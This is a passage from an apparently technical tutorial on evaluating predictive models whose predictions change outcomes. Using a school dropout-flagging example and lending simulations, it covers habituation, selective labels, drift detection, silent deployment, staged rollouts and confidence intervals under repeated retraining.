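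Wang and Baiocchi (2026) focus on this kind of learning in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They split the effect of full deployment into the immediate effect of a first exposure and a habituation effect from repeated use. If flags prevent 12 dropouts per 100 flagged pupils when a counsellor first uses them, but alert fatigue later reduces that by 5, the long-run effect is 7. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. Their design randomly assigns decision-makers to always have the tool, never have it, start at different times, or stop at different times. It can separate the two effects, but the estimates are less precise for a fixed number of decision-makers.

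### When some outcomes stay unknown

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this setting under repeated retraining. In each round the lender deploys a model, people respond to it, and the lender sees everyone's features but only the accepted applicants' labels.

They prove that training on accepted applicants alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the model class allows. Their example has a single feature, which is $-1$ for 90 percent of applicants and $1$ for the rest, and every applicant would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and some limit $B$, and the lender accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least one half. With all the labels, the best choice is $\theta=0$. But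 any positive $\theta$ rejects everyone with $x=-1$, and the loss on the remaining applicants is lowest at $\theta=B$. If $B=3$, the logistic loss among accepted applicants is 0.05, while the loss over all applicants is 2.75, compared with 0.69 for $\theta=0$. The example is extreme because this model cannot predict that everyone repays. It is still a useful warning, because the error occurs without any performative effect and the model's loss on the lender's own data is low.

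Their remedy is to set a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each rejected applicant and train against a smooth upper bound on the worst case. Accepted applicants keep their real labels. The range can be narrow if the chance of repayment changes only gradually with the features, because applicants just below the cutoff must then have a similar chance of repaying to those just above it. In a lending simulation based on credit-score data, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to between 16 and 24 percent after 400 rounds. The resulting model stayed closer to the one trained with every label than any alternative they tested.

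This method needs a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change, which can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues mostly assumed that they knew the limit. Reassuringly, the performative risk stayed at 0.336 when the limit was wrong by 50 percent in either direction. In another experiment, they estimated the limit from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, which is safer. Their training loss is also unsuitable as a risk estimate, because the smooth bound exceeds the expected loss by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, even if the range for a rejected applicant shrinks to the true value.

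For estimating risk, the cost table gives a simpler bound. Suppose 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pupils in the old records moved away, and nobody knows whether they dropped out. If help halves dropout, the cost is 0.5 or 1 for each missing flagged pupil and 0 or 1 for each missing unflagged pupil. The PER is uncertain by $(50\times0.5+50\times1)/1000=0.075$. If the school can justify assuming that 30 to 70 percent of the missing pupils in each group dropped out, the uncertainty falls to 0.03.

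Leaving these pupils out can bias the estimate in either direction. If pupils who move are unusually likely to drop out, omitting the unflagged ones leaves out errors and makes the PER too low. Omitting the flagged ones makes it too high, because flagging a future dropout has a lower loss than flagging another pupil. If the share of missing outcomes differs greatly between flagged and unflagged pupils, the difference is therefore worth investigating before relying on the estimate.

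### What introducing or retraining a system changes

Boeken and colleagues define two quantities that a school should estimate alongside the performative risk. The deployment effect is the average outcome with the system in use minus the average without it. The retraining effect is the average outcome under a retrained model minus the average under the current one. In the pupil example where help halves dropout, the deployment effect is a 15-percentage-point fall in the dropout rate, even though the error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

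Features and outcomes from one setting provably can't identify either effect without further assumptions. An analyst who also knows whom counsellors would tutor in each setting can estimate both effects, provided the conditions given earlier for using counsellors' responses hold.

Before launch, counsellors can say whom they would tutor after seeing the new flags. After launch, the school can keep estimating the deployment effect without switching the system off by having counsellors state a plan for each pupil before they see the flag, then decide after they see it. Suppose counsellors planned to tutor 20 percent of a group of flagged pupils but tutor 80 percent once they see the flags. If 30 percent of tutored pupils and 70 percent of the others drop out, the dropout rate is $0.8\times30+0.2\times70=38$ percent. Without the flags it would have been $0.2\times30+0.8\times70=62$ percent.

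The retraining effect must be estimated again before every update, because records shaped by an earlier model can make the pupils it helped look safe.

### Drift that has nothing to do with predictions

Suppose a new attendance policy cuts every pupil's dropout risk by a fifth between data collection and launch, and the flags have no effect. Dropout among flagged pupils falls from 75 to 60 percent, and the error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.28. An analyst who compares these results with the old records would conclude that the flags reduced dropout and that $a_1=0.8$. If dropout risk had risen, the same comparison could hide a benefit from the flags.

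*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes intrinsic drift and calls changes caused by predictions performative drift. Standard drift detectors can't distinguish the two. In simulations, a detector that monitors for rising error missed the performative drift every time because the predictions were self-fulfilling. A detector that monitors the data usually found the drift but could not identify its cause. Monitoring only the features isn't enough either, because a change in how outcomes arise can reduce accuracy while the features stay the same (*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, 2026).

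Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test that replaces the model's predictions with a checkerboard pattern. It divides a feature's range into blocks, predicts 1 in some and 0 in others, and swaps the two predictions after a set period. If cases of some kind become more or less common when they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably responsible. The test worked well under most intrinsic drift, although it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172 percent of cases were positive. It is also a poor fit for dropout because it requires deliberately wrong predictions and looks for changes in which cases arrive, whereas a dropout flag changes the outcome.

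An unexposed group is more practical. The school runs the candidate on these pupils and records the flags without showing them to anyone, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. Drift affects both groups, but the response to flags affects only the exposed one. If schools are assigned to the groups at random, comparing the groups separates the two causes, and the unexposed pupils' records can replace the old ones in the PER.

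### A staged launch

The school should write down what it expects before it shows any flags. If 40 to 80 percent of a flagged pupil's risk remains after help, the PER for the original candidate is between 0.31 and 0.43. Allowing for sampling error widens that range to about 0.285 to 0.456. The expected number of dropouts is between 270 and 390 per 1,000 pupils. If dropout takes years to observe, the school can use a shorter outcome, such as leaving within a year, but it must recompute the estimate and the constants for that outcome.

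The first day of a silent run provides the first check. The candidate should flag about 40 percent of pupils, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 independent records. If it flags 50 percent, the pupils have changed since the school collected the old data, and the flags can't have caused the change because nobody has seen them.

The school authority then randomly chooses 20 schools to use the flags and 20 to continue silently, with 50 pupils in each. Suppose these are the first outcomes:

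| | Old records | Schools without visible flags | Schools with visible flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropouts among 400 flagged pupils | 300 | 240 | 180 |
| Dropouts among 600 other pupils | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| All dropouts | 450 | 360 | 300 |
| Candidate's error rate | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The error rate of 0.34 is inside the recorded range and close to the PER of 0.37 for the middle value, $a_1=0.6$. If the records are independent, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the estimate looks fine on this evidence alone. The old records also appear to confirm the multiplier, since dropout among flagged pupils fell from 75 to 45 percent, and $45/75=0.6$.

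This agreement is partly luck, because dropout also fell by a fifth in the schools without visible flags. The right comparison is therefore 45 percent with 60 percent, which gives a multiplier of 0.75. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85 if outcomes are independent, and from about 0.6 to 0.9 if outcomes within a school have a correlation of 0.05. Drift accounts for 90 of the 150 fewer dropouts per 1,000 pupils, and the flags for only 60. An authority that took the error rate as confirmation of $a_1=0.6$ would have expected the flags to prevent 120 dropouts per 1,000 pupils, twice as many as they did.

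Unflagged pupils dropped out at the same rate in both sets of schools, so there is no sign that the flags affected them. But with 600 pupils in each group, the data can't rule out a difference of about 4.5 percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more after allowing for clustering. If the two rates had clearly differed, the authority would have needed to check whether flagged pupils were taking up teachers' time or tutoring places that others used to get. Splitting the flagged pupils into several risk groups would also allow the linearity test from the randomised trial.

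Before extending the programme, the authority should check that the number of tutoring places will grow with the number of flags. It can let the remaining schools join at different times, so that those still waiting serve as a temporary comparison group. Once every school uses the flags, there is no comparison group, and later drift is much harder to separate from the programme's effect. It then becomes more useful to ask counsellors for their plans before they see a flag.

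### Uncertainty over successive deployments

If the school retrains its model on each new round of outcomes, sampling errors carry over. An error in the first model changes whom the school helps, which changes the data used to train the second. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence regions that account for this. For a model with one parameter, their formula for the variance is

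$$V_{t+1}=g^2\,V_t+s^2,$$

where $s^2$ comes from sampling in the current round and $g$ is how much a small change in the deployed parameter changes the next one.

In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, $g$ was about 0.57. After many rounds, the variance approaches $s^2/(1-g^2)$, so the true standard error is about 1.22 times the one calculated from the latest round alone. A nominal 95 percent interval that ignores the earlier rounds should contain the true value about 89 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues found 88.8 percent, and 94.7 percent with their correction. In a simulation based on data about an educational intervention, $g$ was about 0.13, and ignoring the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

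These intervals are for the model's parameters, not its performative risk. The school can estimate the risk of the model currently in use by counting errors in the latest outcomes. Unless the analyst already knows how the data respond to the model, estimating $g$ requires deploying a slightly altered version of the model for each parameter, which few schools could do.
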